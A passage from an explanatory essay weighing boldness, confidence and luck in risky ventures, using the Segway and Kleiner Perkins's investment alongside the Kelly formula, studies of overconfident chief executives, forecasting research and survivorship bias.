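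The advice to be bolder applies mainly to small, repeated investments. McKinsey suggests ignoring risk and considering only the average return when a project takes less than 5% to 10% of a company's total investment budget. It thinks chief executives are right to be cautious about large, one-off investments, because a failure could put the whole company in financial trouble. The Segway was a large, one-off investment for Kamen's company.

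### What Kleiner Perkins had to believe

The Segway was a much smaller risk for Kleiner Perkins. The firm paid $38 million for about 7.5% of a company that it thought could be worth $5 billion within five years. At that valuation, its share would have been worth $375 million, almost ten times what it paid. If every other outcome returned nothing, the investment would need about a 10% chance of success to break even on average.

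That leaves out two costs. A growing company usually raises more money by selling new shares, which reduces the fraction that earlier investors own. Investors also want a return for waiting. The table shows what happens if new shares cut the value of the firm's stake by a fifth, and if the firm wanted a return of 20% a year. Both figures are illustrations.

| Assumptions | Value of the stake at $5 billion | Chance of success needed |
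|---|---|---|
| No dilution, no charge for waiting | $375 million | 10% |
| Dilution by a fifth | $300 million | 13% |
| 20% a year for waiting | $375 million | 25% |
| Both | $300 million | 32% |

These requirements would be lower if other outcomes were included. The firm would have made a profit if the company had been worth more than about $507 million, far less than $5 billion. A 20% chance of a company worth $1 billion, for example, would have added $15 million to the average return.

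Doerr could therefore have had good reason to invest even if he thought the Segway would probably fail. His bet could also have been reasonable even if his public forecast, that the company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any before it, was not. If he believed that forecast, he may have made a defensible investment for a bad reason.

It is less clear whether the investment was reasonable. Only 6% of the start-ups in Kerr and colleagues' data returned more than five times the money invested, and the Segway had to return almost ten times. Doerr needed reason to think it was much more promising than a typical start-up. Kamen's record as an inventor was one reason, but he was inexperienced at selling to consumers, which was cause for doubt.

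The price made the bet harder to justify. If Kleiner Perkins had invested at a valuation of $50 million, a rise to $5 billion would have given it Bezos's 100-fold payoff. At $507 million, the same success would have returned only about ten times the investment, so the Segway had to be about ten times as likely to succeed for the bet to be equally good.

The firm could afford to lose its Segway investment. It had put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, the same amount as Sequoia. If its stake did as well as Sequoia's, the gain would have covered about 100 losses the size of the Segway one. Doerr was also an early investor in Amazon, whose sales rose from $15.7 million in 1996 to $147.8 million in 1997. Bezos announced in his letter for 2015 that Amazon had become the fastest company ever to reach $100 billion in annual sales.

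These successes show that the firm's approach could make money, but they are weak evidence about whether $38 million was a sensible price for 7.5% of Segway. If the true chance of success was 2%, the investment was bad, however much the firm later made from a search engine.

### How much to stake

An investor who staked all their capital on Bezos's bet would have a 90% chance of losing it. The Kelly formula, which gives the best stake in Haghani and Dewey's coin game, also applies to long shots. It is based on the fact that wins and losses multiply an investor's capital.

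Suppose an investor stakes a fraction f of her capital on a bet with probability p of success, and each dollar staked brings b dollars of profit if it succeeds. A win multiplies her capital by 1 + bf, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of N bets, she wins about pN times and loses about (1 − p)N times. Her capital has then changed by a factor of about

(1 + bf)<sup>pN</sup> × (1 − f)<sup>(1 − p)N</sup>.

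The fraction that makes this as large as possible is

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

If the answer is zero or negative, she should stake nothing. For an even-money bet, b is 1, so the formula becomes 2p − 1, as in the coin game.

In Bezos's example, p is 0.1. A 100-fold return includes the original dollar, so b is 99. The best stake is 0.1 − 0.9/99, or about 9% of the investor's capital. In a typical run of ten such bets, she would win once and lose nine times. Staking 9% of her current capital each time would leave her with a little over 4 times her starting capital, while staking 1% would leave her with 1.8 times her starting capital. If she staked 50% each time, she would lose 90% of her money despite the one win.

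The right stake depends heavily on the true chance of success:

| True chance of a 100-fold return | Average return per dollar | Share of capital to stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 9% |
| 5% | $5 | 4% |
| 2% | $2 | 1% |
| 1% | $1 | Nothing |

People who overrate their chances will therefore also stake too much. If a bet returns $100 per dollar staked, an investor who believes the chance of success is 10% might stake 9% of her capital each time. If the chance is really 1%, these bets break even on average, but in a typical run of 100, with one success, she would lose more than 99.9% of her capital. She would need a true chance of about 4% to avoid growing poorer in the long run. At 3%, each dollar still returns $3 on average, but she would slowly go broke on bets that were worth making at a smaller size.

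The formula can justify much bolder bets, but an investor has to estimate the odds before she can use it. If she can't tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance, she can't tell whether to stake 9% of her capital or nothing. This is a serious problem for the view that what most people lack is appetite for risk. The usual advice when the odds are uncertain is to stake less than the formula gives. An investor with modest judgement can then still profit from long shots by making small bets.

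The same calculation shows roughly how much capital Kleiner Perkins needed. Success would have returned almost ten times its stake, so b is about 8.9. Ignoring dilution and delay, a 15% chance of success would justify staking about 5% of its capital, so a $38 million stake would suit an investor with around $700 million. At a 12% chance, the investor would need about $1.8 billion, and at 10% the formula would not justify investing at all.

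### An investor with many bets and a founder with one

The Kelly formula assumes that the investor can divide her money as she likes and bet again. Venture capitalists come close to this. Suppose one splits $100 million equally among 20 unrelated ventures, each with a 10% chance of returning 100 times its cost. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a single success brings in $500 million. A founder who has put everything into one of those ventures has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing.

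Spreading money across many ventures helps an investor less if those ventures tend to fail together. Venture capitalists who invested in the spring of 2000 faced this risk, because the end of the dot-com boom hurt many start-ups at once. Kerr and colleagues report that companies first funded during booms fail most often but are worth more when they succeed.

Founders can't easily follow the formula, because nobody can commit just 9% of a career to a company, and half a factory may be of little use. They can reduce their risk by selling part of the company, but Kamen did so only reluctantly. He kept about 85% of the company, and with it most of the risk. He wasn't staking everything, though, because he still had DEKA's income from other inventions.

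The difference also affects what sort of company each side should want. A modest but fairly safe business might have suited Kamen well. If the Segway company had been worth $200 million, his 85% would have been worth $170 million, but Kleiner Perkins's 7.5% would have been worth $15 million, less than half of what it had paid. The firm needed an enormous success, so a plan that made a small success more likely would have done little for it.

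Kerr and colleagues note that investors who think about their whole portfolio don't always want what a founder wants. But Kamen doesn't seem to have needed pushing into the larger gamble. He had planned a factory that made sense only if the Segway became a mass-market product.

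## The view that great confidence helps bets succeed

A founder can change a venture's chance of success, which the calculations for Kleiner Perkins treated as fixed in the Segway's case. If his certainty persuades investors to fund the venture, engineers to join it and everyone to keep going after setbacks, it may become more likely to succeed. People who take this view doubt that boldness and judgement can be cleanly separated, because a founder who saw the odds accurately might do less to improve them.

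The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has described "unbridled confidence and arrogance" as key characteristics of successful business visionaries. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, quote him and collect several theories of how overconfidence might help. Overconfident people may carry out their decisions better. They may also take risks that would benefit shareholders but that a cautious manager would refuse, or run experiments that teach other people something. Only better execution makes a given bet more likely to succeed, because taking more risks just means making more bets, and the lessons of a failed experiment often benefit someone else.

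### Kamen's test rides

Kamen won people over by putting them on the machine and trotting alongside, telling them that people would soon be "Gingering" to work. According to Dan Kois in Slate, he did this with possible manufacturing partners, investors and engineers he wanted to hire, and nearly all of them broke into a "dopey grin". Steve Kemper, who called Kamen the most incredible salesperson you'll ever see, spent 18 months reporting on the project before he had a publisher.

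It is hard to say how much of this was due to Kamen's belief and how much to the machine. The television presenter Diane Sawyer said "That can't be it" at the unveiling, then grinned like everyone else when she rode one. Kois grinned the same way about 20 years later on a rented Segway in Washington, when nobody was asking him to invest.

Kamen's confidence probably helped sustain the engineering. Balancing a person on two wheels took about ten thousand measurements and calculations a second. He liked to say that anything worth doing takes at least a decade, and a founder who expected to fail might have stopped paying for the work long before it succeeded.

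But the same certainty hindered the project. Kamen wanted only engineers who would come to New Hampshire on faith, so he couldn't hire enough. Recruiting on faith also tends to keep out doubters. A clerk at the rental shop told Kois that the clever people behind the Segway had needed "one dumb person in the room". Kamen also mocked his marketing staff as "the Three Marketeers" and didn't give them what they needed to do their job.

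### How researchers measure a chief executive's confidence

One inventor's case can't show whether great confidence helps on average. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate compared executives at 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 by looking at what they did with their own money.

Chief executives often receive stock options, which give them the right to buy company shares later at a price set when the options are granted. Suppose that price is $50 and the shares rise to $83.50. The executive can then buy a share for $50 and immediately sell it for a gain of $33.50, so the option is 67% "in the money".

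An ordinary investor would usually wait to exercise an option, because the shares may rise further and the rest of her savings are elsewhere. A chief executive has more reason to exercise early. He can't sell the option or bet against his own company's shares, and his pay, other shares and career all depend on the company. Malmendier and Tate calculate that an executive with a typical dislike of risk and two-thirds of his wealth in company stock should exercise at least some of an option that is 67% in the money with five years left.

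Many executives don't exercise their stock options when they could profit from doing so. Malmendier and Tate classed an executive as overconfident if he repeatedly passed up such gains, or if he held an option into its final year. They called the second group "Longholders", and it included 85 of the 661 chief executives. Half the options held that long were at least 253% in the money at the start of the last year, so if the exercise price was $50, the share was worth at least $176. They also used a measure based on whether executives habitually bought more of their company's shares.

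This behaviour suggests overestimation rather than overprecision, because an executive who was too sure of the future share price would see less value in waiting for an unexpected change.

Executives might have other reasons to hold on. The table lists the main ones that Malmendier and Tate considered, and also draws on their later work on takeovers.

| Reason for holding the option | What one would then expect | What they found |
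|---|---|---|
| Inside information | Holding pays better than cashing in | Executives who held past the 67% mark beat the S&P 500 share index only 46% of the time |
| Showing investors that the company is sound | Investors welcome the executive's takeovers | Investors reacted worse to them |
| Procrastination | The executive neglects his other investments too | More than 68% of Longholders had made other trades in the previous two years |
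| Delaying a tax bill | No connection with how he runs the company | His company invested and bought other companies differently |
| High tolerance for risk | Sound takeovers, and no special dislike of paying with shares | Worse takeovers, more often paid for in cash |

Tolerance for risk is the most important alternative explanation, because if it were right, the supposed measure of overconfidence would measure appetite for risk instead. Malmendier and Tate argue that an executive who merely minded risk less would still choose good takeovers. They can't rule out that some executives enjoy risk, but that wouldn't explain why those executives avoid paying with shares. Mistaken belief fits the whole pattern better than appetite for risk, though the belief is only inferred from trades.

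Late exercise may also be a sign of lower ability. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Longholders tended to have traits associated with both overconfidence and lower ability. According to the paper's abstract, their unusual pattern of investment remained after the researchers controlled for ability. Even so, a comparison of "overconfident" executives with others may partly be a comparison of weaker executives with stronger ones.

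### Investment and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives rely more than others on the cash their companies already have, though they should rely on it less if great confidence attracts money. For each additional dollar of cash flow, executives who had held options past the 67% mark increased investment by about 23 cents more than other executives did. Among the fifth of companies most dependent on selling shares to raise money, the difference for Longholders was about 50 cents.

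They argue that an overconfident executive thinks investors undervalue his company, so he sees selling them new shares as giving part of it away. He therefore spends freely when the company has cash and cuts back when it doesn't. Kamen similarly turned down Steve Jobs's money, although he said his concern was control, not price. A founder's confidence may attract investors but make him less willing to accept their money.

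Takeovers are a better test of whether confidence helps a bet succeed, because an executive who buys a company then runs it and can work to make the purchase succeed. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) cites Warren Buffett's observation that many managers buy poor companies believing they can transform them, but that he had seen very few do so.

In their sample of 394 companies, Longholders made at least one acquisition in 16% of years and other chief executives in 11%. The odds of an acquisition, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, were 65% higher for Longholders. The difference also appeared within companies. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane never held an option until it expired and bought no companies in the four years studied. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some until they expired and made four acquisitions in 11 years.

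Investors disliked the Longholders' deals. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market when its chief executive was a Longholder, and by 0.12% when he or she was not. Longholders were about 11% of the chief executives, but their deals accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost around these announcements.

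Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong about a takeover. But if buyers' belief in their deals regularly turned poor-looking ones into good ones, investors should have learned to welcome confident buyers. Investors reacted even worse to the deals that Longholders made after first holding an option to expiry, with an average fall of 1.60%.

### Patents and research

Overconfident executives look much better in studies of innovation. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, used Malmendier and Tate's option data for 290 companies and 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994. They counted each company's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, a rough sign of importance. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% rise in this count.

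Part of the rise came from higher spending. Overconfident executives spent about 17% more on research, or 15% according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. But their companies also got more from each dollar, producing about 28% more citation-weighted patents relative to past research spending. These patents drew on a wider range of earlier technology, which suggests that the executives took their companies in new directions.

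The effect was larger in competitive industries, which Galasso and Simcoe identified by their low profit margins. It was also larger when the chief executive was chairman and president as well, and so had more freedom to change course.

Innovative companies might simply prefer to hire confident people. To check, Galasso and Simcoe examined 28 cases in which an overconfident chief executive replaced someone who was not overconfident or whom they couldn't classify. Citation-weighted patents had not been rising noticeably before these changes, but afterwards they rose by 55% more than they did after the arrival of a chief executive who was not overconfident. Comparing new arrivals with each other matters because Bereskin and Hsu (2011), in *New Dogs New Tricks*, found that innovation tends to increase after any change of chief executive. Still, 28 cases is a small sample, and patents are very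 unevenly spread. A typical company in the sample received one patent a year, while the average was 28 patents.

Hirshleifer and colleagues studied 1993 to 2003 and also found that overconfident executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents and citations for a given amount of research spending, but only in innovative industries. The result held when the researchers left out executives who had recently joined, which makes selective hiring a less likely explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) reported that companies run by overconfident executives had more volatile shares, but not lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets.

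Overconfidence in managers is associated with both bad takeovers and good research. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that most managers are too cautious about research, so overconfidence pushes them closer to the right amount of risk. In a takeover, it leads them to overrate how well they can run a larger company.

That explanation could hold even if confidence doesn't improve the odds of success. In Galasso and Simcoe's mathematical model, overconfident executives innovate more because they underestimate the chance of failure, but the true chance depends only on their ability and the competition. Two errors partly cancel out, as they did for the cautious but optimistic executive in the last section. The higher number of patents per research dollar is better evidence that confidence improves results, though Galasso and Simcoe note that companies with overconfident executives may just have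 been quicker to file for patents.

Patents also don't show whether a product sells. DEKA filed many patents on the Segway's technology, including one with a drawing of a single-wheeled board like those people now ride around cities. These patents could have made the project look productive in Galasso and Simcoe's data even while the machines went unsold. Research on products gives the view less support. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, cite an earlier study that linked overconfidence to unsuccessful pioneering products. They add that researchers know less about how overconfident executives affect breakthroughs than about how they affect innovation in general.

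### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a different reason to value overconfidence. In 1967, after studying eleven development projects financed by the World Bank, he argued that people underrate their own ability to solve problems, so they would never start a project if they saw its difficulties clearly. When they underrate the difficulties too, they start, get into trouble and find solutions they couldn't have foreseen. He called whatever conceals the difficulties the "hiding hand", a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

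His best-known example was a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. Its planners expected to use bamboo from nearby forests, but soon after the mill opened the bamboo flowered and died, as some species do every few decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere, brought it in by river and began research on other fast-growing plants. They ended up with a more varied supply than before. If the planners had known the bamboo would die, they might not have built the mill.

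Bent Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). If Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than expected should usually bring benefits that exceed expectations by even more. Only about one in five of the just over 2,000 projects they studied fitted this pattern. In the rest, the planners had been too optimistic about benefits as well as costs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think Hirschman's cases attract attention because they are surprising rather than typical.

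Their test compares results with forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the projects were worth doing. A railway that carries fewer passengers than forecast may still be worth its cost. A success rate of one in five could also be good if the successes were large enough to pay for the failures, as they can be in venture capital. That is less likely for a dam or a railway, because its capacity limits its benefits.

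The Segway's engineers had an experience something like the one Hirschman described. They ran into problems that nobody had fully foreseen and solved them well enough to build a machine that people loved to ride. But their ingenuity helped much less when the problem was a lack of customers.

### Building a product and finding buyers

A new product's chance of success is the chance that it gets built multiplied by the chance that people then want it. A founder's confidence can bring in money and staff, which makes the product more likely to get built, but it has much less influence on whether people want the product.

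Suppose a venture costs $20 million if its founder gives up during development and $100 million if he completes and launches the product. Once launched, the product brings in $1 billion if people want it and nothing if they don't. The founder has a 40% chance of completing the product with ordinary confidence and an 80% chance with great confidence. The table shows the average result.

| Chance that people want the product | Ordinary confidence | Great confidence |
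|---|---|---|
| 5% | Loss of $32 million | Loss of $44 million |
| 20% | Gain of $28 million | Gain of $76 million |

In both rows, great confidence doubles the chance of success. In the upper row it also makes the venture a worse bet, because the founder is more likely to spend the full $100 million on something nobody wants. With these figures, greater confidence improves the bet only if the chance that people want the product is above 8%. Much like appetite in the betting formula from the first section, confidence can make a venture a better or a worse bet, depending on how good the venture is. Judgement is therefore no less important, because someone still has to estimate whether the chance is above 8%.

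Confidence can create demand for some products. People join a new payment system partly because they expect others to join, so a founder who convinces everyone that it will succeed may make it succeed. Jobs hoped for something similar when he predicted that cities would be designed around the Segway. If millions of people had bought Segways, cities might well have made room for them. But the publicity of 2001 gave confidence about as good a chance to create demand as it could have had, and few people bought a Segway because they expected everyone else to.

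### Public confidence and private belief

Confidence helps mostly through its effect on other people. Investors and recruits respond to how certain a founder seems, but the founder decides how large a factory to lease based on his own estimate of the chance of success. In principle, he could sell the product with great confidence in public while privately putting that chance at 10% and keeping a small factory until orders arrived.

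Showing confidence and having it do tend to go together. Malmendier and Tate also searched the business press for articles that called chief executives "confident" or "optimistic" rather than, say, "cautious" or "frugal". Executives described as confident were more likely to be those who held their options too long, and the press measure gave similar results for acquisitions. Confidence may be hard to fake for years, or few executives may try. Kamen doesn't seem to have been faking, since he spent his own money and leased a 77,000-square-foot factory.

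A founder who fakes confidence is also asking investors to pay a price, and employees to move their families, based on odds he doesn't believe. If he tells them his real estimate, he may lose some of them, though perhaps not the ones who would be most useful when something goes wrong.

Kamen's own laboratory suggests that people can work hard without being told they will succeed. He called failed experiments "frog-kissing", expected his engineers to have plenty of them, and thought anyone who wasn't failing wasn't being ambitious enough. The engineers still worked nights and weekends in Ginger's early days. Kamen was open about the odds of any single experiment, and was certain only that people would want the machine.

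## The view that luck decides most outcomes

If people had wanted the Segway, they would have taken Kamen's certainty for foresight. People who think that luck decides most outcomes doubt that success or failure could reveal much about his judgement. In the example from the first section, a failure lowered the chance that the decision had been good only from 50% to 49%. Some people who hold this view also claim that a person who correctly predicts a huge success may be a worse forecaster than those who failed to predict it.

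### Why a correct bold forecast can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) supports this claim with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional economic forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare. According to NYU Stern's summary of the paper, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, managers who consider all the available information therefore seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a promising sign predict them often and are occasionally right.

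Suppose that ten of 1,000 new products will become big hits, and that test users are excited about eight of those ten and 99 of the other 990. Their excitement is a promising sign, but only eight of the 107 products they are excited about, or 7.5%, become hits. A careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no never predicts a hit, because a hit is unlikely even when test users are excited. An excitable forecaster predicts a hit every time test users are excited.

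| | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Hits predicted | 0 | 107 |
| Hits called correctly | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mistakes | 10 | 101 |
| Right overall | 99% | 90% |

A magazine that wanted to interview someone who had predicted a hit would have to choose the excitable forecaster, even though that forecaster made ten times as many mistakes.

Forecasts of quantities work in much the same way. Say that inflation averages 3%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of one percentage point. Each forecaster sees an early reading of next year's inflation, and the reading's error also has a standard deviation of one point. The best forecast then lies halfway between the average and the reading:

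forecast = 3% + 0.5 × (reading − 3%).

Reference class forecasting makes the same kind of correction to an executive's guess. A forecaster who sees a reading of 5% should forecast 4%, but one who trusts the reading completely will forecast 5%. If inflation and the errors in the readings both follow a bell curve, the trusting forecaster's typical error is 1 point and the careful forecaster's is 0.7. Yet the trusting forecaster correctly predicts inflation above 5% about ten times as often.

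The product example treats missing a hit and backing a flop as equally bad, which is unrealistic for an investor. If each product costs $1 million to back and a hit returns $100 million, the excitable forecaster spends $107 million and gets back $800 million. The careful forecaster would make the same investments if asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, because a 7.5% chance is enough to justify the bet at that payoff. If a hit returns only $10 million, the same bets lose $27 million. As with Bezos's long shots, large enough payoffs can make even a poor forecaster rich.

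Better evidence would also change the result. If test users got excited about the same eight hits but only two other products, someone who predicted a hit whenever they got excited would make four mistakes in 1,000, fewer than the careful forecaster who never predicts a hit. A correct bold forecast is a sign of poor judgement only in fields where the available evidence is too weak to justify boldness.

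### The Wall Street Journal forecasters

Denrell and Fang tested the idea on forecasts of interest rates and inflation published in the Wall Street Journal. In an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six in all, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

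Sung Won Sohn, the head of a financial company, made the most accurate forecast in the last survey in the data. He predicted high inflation when most people expected it to be low. He said he got the idea from visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which led him to reason that people must have money to spend. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

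According to a critical post on the investment blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang looked for forecasts more than 20% above or below the average forecast, in cases where the outcome was also that far from the average. They found a correlation of 0.53 between how often a forecaster made such calls and the forecaster's average error. That is a fairly strong relationship, though it leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

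The critic complains that the correlation is close to automatic, since people who often stray from the average forecast will tend to have large errors. This mostly restates Denrell and Fang's argument. The critic's other complaint, that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, is more serious because three years contain few real surprises. A forecaster who kept predicting a financial crash would have had a poor record throughout that period and a better one by 2008.

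The forecasters may also have had a reason to be bold. Denrell said he chose them because they had no incentive to make optimistic predictions, unlike television pundits, who need viewers. But the Journal ranked them, and a forecaster who wants to finish first out of 55 has little to gain from agreeing with the others. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms compete to have the best results in an industry. With enough competitors, the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. A forecaster who understands this might publish an extreme number while privately expecting something ordinary. In that case, the poor record reflects a large appetite for risk rather than poor judgement.

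The laboratory experiments deal with part of this problem, because their subjects weren't competing for newspaper publicity. Denrell reported that the people who made wild but successful bets were again the worst predictors on average, and thought personality was the cause.

He went on to claim in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". He compared start-ups with trading, where results vary so much that unskilled people can get rich, and contrasted both with sprinting, where nobody reaches an Olympic final by luck. Three years of inflation forecasts can't establish so strong a claim about entrepreneurs, but they do make it unwise to trust someone's next bet just because the last one was both unlikely and right.

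The blog post *Predicting a hit* applies the argument to established companies that fail to respond to a disruptive new technology. Few new technologies turn out to be disruptive, so a company that ignores most of them may have good judgement, even though it will look slow when one succeeds. Conversely, if the Segway's enthusiasts had also been enthusiastic about dozens of other inventions, a single success would not have shown that they could recognise a good invention.

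### Hits that lead to more hits

Success can also exaggerate differences in ability, because it tends to bring more success. Radio stations play a song that is already popular, which makes it more popular still. Liu and Tsay describe a study of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next single, on average.

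Some decline after a hit is normal, because any very good result is likely to include some good luck that is unlikely to repeat. But that alone would still leave the top acts ahead of the rest next time. For them to fall behind, the biggest hits must depend more on luck than the moderate ones do. Liu and Tsay's example is the South Korean singer PSY, whose "Gangnam Style" video spread far more widely than anybody had expected.

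This makes it hard to know how much credit Doerr deserves for investing early in Amazon. An online shop with many customers attracts more sellers, who attract more customers, so a modest early advantage can grow into an enormous one. Amazon's size shows how profitable the investment was but exaggerates how much better Doerr's choice was than backing a rival.

One way to separate luck from skill is to look for success that lasts. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* describes a study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years, which found fewer than 350 whose performance could be distinguished from random variation. A company needed at least ten years in the top 10% to stand out. The other 98.6% may still have had some skill, since a company could be consistently a little better than its competitors without being distinguishable from random variation.

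### What successful companies have in common

Business books often try to explain success by studying successful companies. In 2003 Denrell, then at Stanford, argued that this method makes risky practices look better than they are. According to an article by Krakovsky (2004) for Stanford's business school, Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought a founder would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad project costs far more when somebody sticks with it and persuades others to pay. Kamen was also unusually persistent and able to win support for projects that most people doubted.

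Risky practices produce both very good and very bad results, and the companies with very bad results tend to disappear. Suppose 1,000 companies follow a steady strategy that returns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Another 1,000 follow a risky strategy that returns 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Any company that loses more than 10% closes.

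| After one year | Steady strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, all companies | 10% | 5% |
| Companies that close | 0 | 227 |
| Average return, survivors | 10% | 12.8% |
| Companies returning more than 50% | 0 | 12 |

A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that the risky strategy was better, even though it halves the average return. One who studied only the 12 star performers would find that all of them had taken big risks.

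The same selection can make survivors look as if they have learned something. The failure rate of new companies rises at first, then falls as they get older. Liu and Tsay point out that this pattern doesn't require managers to improve with experience, because it also appears when a company's resources rise and fall at random and the company closes when they run out. The unlucky companies soon close, leaving the lucky ones that have built up reserves to keep them going.

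This bias is hard to correct because failed companies don't leave good records. Denrell thinks there is also a psychological obstacle, because people call the same behaviour "visionary" after a good result and "reckless" after a bad one. When he asked some experts on best practice whether they had looked at failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

His argument weakens several lessons people draw from famous founders, including the value of persistence, but it doesn't show that the risky strategy is always worse. It is worse in the table because its assumed average return is lower. In venture capital, risky bets may have a higher average return than safer ones, but a fair comparison has to count the failures.

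### The right idea at the wrong time

Luck could matter even to someone who predicts the future correctly. In the essay *Timing Technology*, Gwern Branwen argues that people often foresee which technologies will succeed but not when, and that a company launched a few years too early fails just as surely as one with a bad idea.

Branwen's main example is a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's researchers expected people to carry pocket computers and use fast networks, and they were largely right. But few of the people who later made fortunes from these things appear in the book. General Magic had a similar vision of small touchscreen devices in 1989, but Apple and Google were the ones who eventually succeeded with them. Pets.com was right that Americans would buy pet food online, but its shares became worthless. Chewy, which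 sells mainly pet food, was worth about $37 billion in mid-2021.

Founders can't easily tell when the moment is right, because it often depends on parts that other industries make. Virtual reality headsets needed cheap screens, sensors and batteries, which became available only after manufacturers had made billions of smartphones. Researchers knew for decades that the lack of such parts was a problem, but they had little reason to announce that everyone should stop work for 20 years. Founders also can't safely wait until the time is obviously right, because by then someone who kept trying will have succeeded.

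Investors who foresee a technology's success also have to pick the right company, because they can't buy shares in the technology itself. Somebody who knew in 2000 that social networks would be enormous would still have had to find Facebook, which didn't exist yet. Of the 272 car companies in 1909, only three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt.

Branwen concludes that society needs people to keep retrying old ideas even though most of them will fail. He compares this with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. It picks each option with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best. An option with a 5% chance of being the best gets 5% of the attempts, so a few failures make it less likely to be tried but never rule it out. This works well for a society with thousands of founders, but badly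 for most of the founders, who each get only a few attempts and bear the losses themselves.

The argument explains some famous failures well, but its examples are ideas that eventually worked. An idea from the 1980s that never worked is much less likely to appear in such a list. Branwen's cases therefore show that sound ideas can fail because of timing, but not what share of failures were sound ideas. Denrell's warning about studying only survivors applies to ideas as much as to companies. The Segway is a mixed case, because small electric vehicles later sold in huge numbers but the original machine never sold well.

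### Founders who succeed twice

If success were entirely luck, founders who had succeeded once would be no more likely than others to succeed the next time. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records of 8,753 founders whose companies appeared in a venture capital database between 1986 and 2000. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or had filed to do so, by the end of 2007. With other factors held equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next venture, compared with 22% for founders who had previously failed and 21% for first-time founders.

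A previous success therefore raises the chance by nine percentage points, or a little over two-fifths. That is a real advantage, though 70% of previously successful founders still fail to repeat their success. Founders who failed seem to learn almost nothing that helps their next company go public. The comparison probably overstates how well they do, because the database includes only those who managed to raise venture capital again, and investors had presumably turned away many of the weaker ones.

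Gompers and colleagues also tried to separate skill at market timing from other skills. They scored each founder's market timing by the success rate of other start-ups founded in the same industry and year. For example, 52% of computer companies founded in 1983 eventually went public, but only 18% of those founded in 1985 did. They treated any success beyond what the industry and year would predict as a sign of good management or a good idea.

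Timing mattered more. Founders who had succeeded in a good industry and year were far more likely to succeed again than those who had succeeded in a bad one, and more likely to pick a good industry and year the next time. This conflicts with Branwen's claim that nobody can predict the right moment.

Both could be partly right, because going public depends on whether investors are eager to buy shares. Pets.com counts as a success by this measure because it went public. A founder may be good at noticing what investors are excited about without knowing when customers will be ready. The evidence for timing skill also comes mostly from the years of the internet boom, since 714 of the 1,037 later ventures in the data first appeared between 1995 and 1999.

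Reputation could explain some of the persistence. Engineers, suppliers and customers prefer to deal with a company they expect to survive, and a founder's earlier success makes them more confident that it will. Even a founder who had merely been lucky the first time would then have a better chance the second time. Gompers and colleagues found signs of this. Founders with good timing in their first venture went on to beat other companies in the same industry and year in their next one. Founders who had beaten their peers the first time didn't go on to show better timing, though they should have if good timing and good management simply went together.

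The effect is also far too small to see in one person's career. Suppose a founder's true chance of success is 30% and the average founder's is 21%. A statistician would need results from about 140 of the founder's ventures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Founders in the data started ventures more than five years apart on average, so 140 ventures would take about 700 years.

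Investors can build up a record faster. Companies backed by more experienced venture capital firms are more likely to succeed, but Gompers and colleagues found this advantage only when the founder was new or had previously failed. Skill at choosing bets could explain this pattern, if experienced investors are good at spotting promising people before their talent is obvious. The pattern could also arise without such skill, if experienced investors gave inexperienced founders more useful help or if the best new founders approached the most famous firms first.

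### Ratings of new inventions

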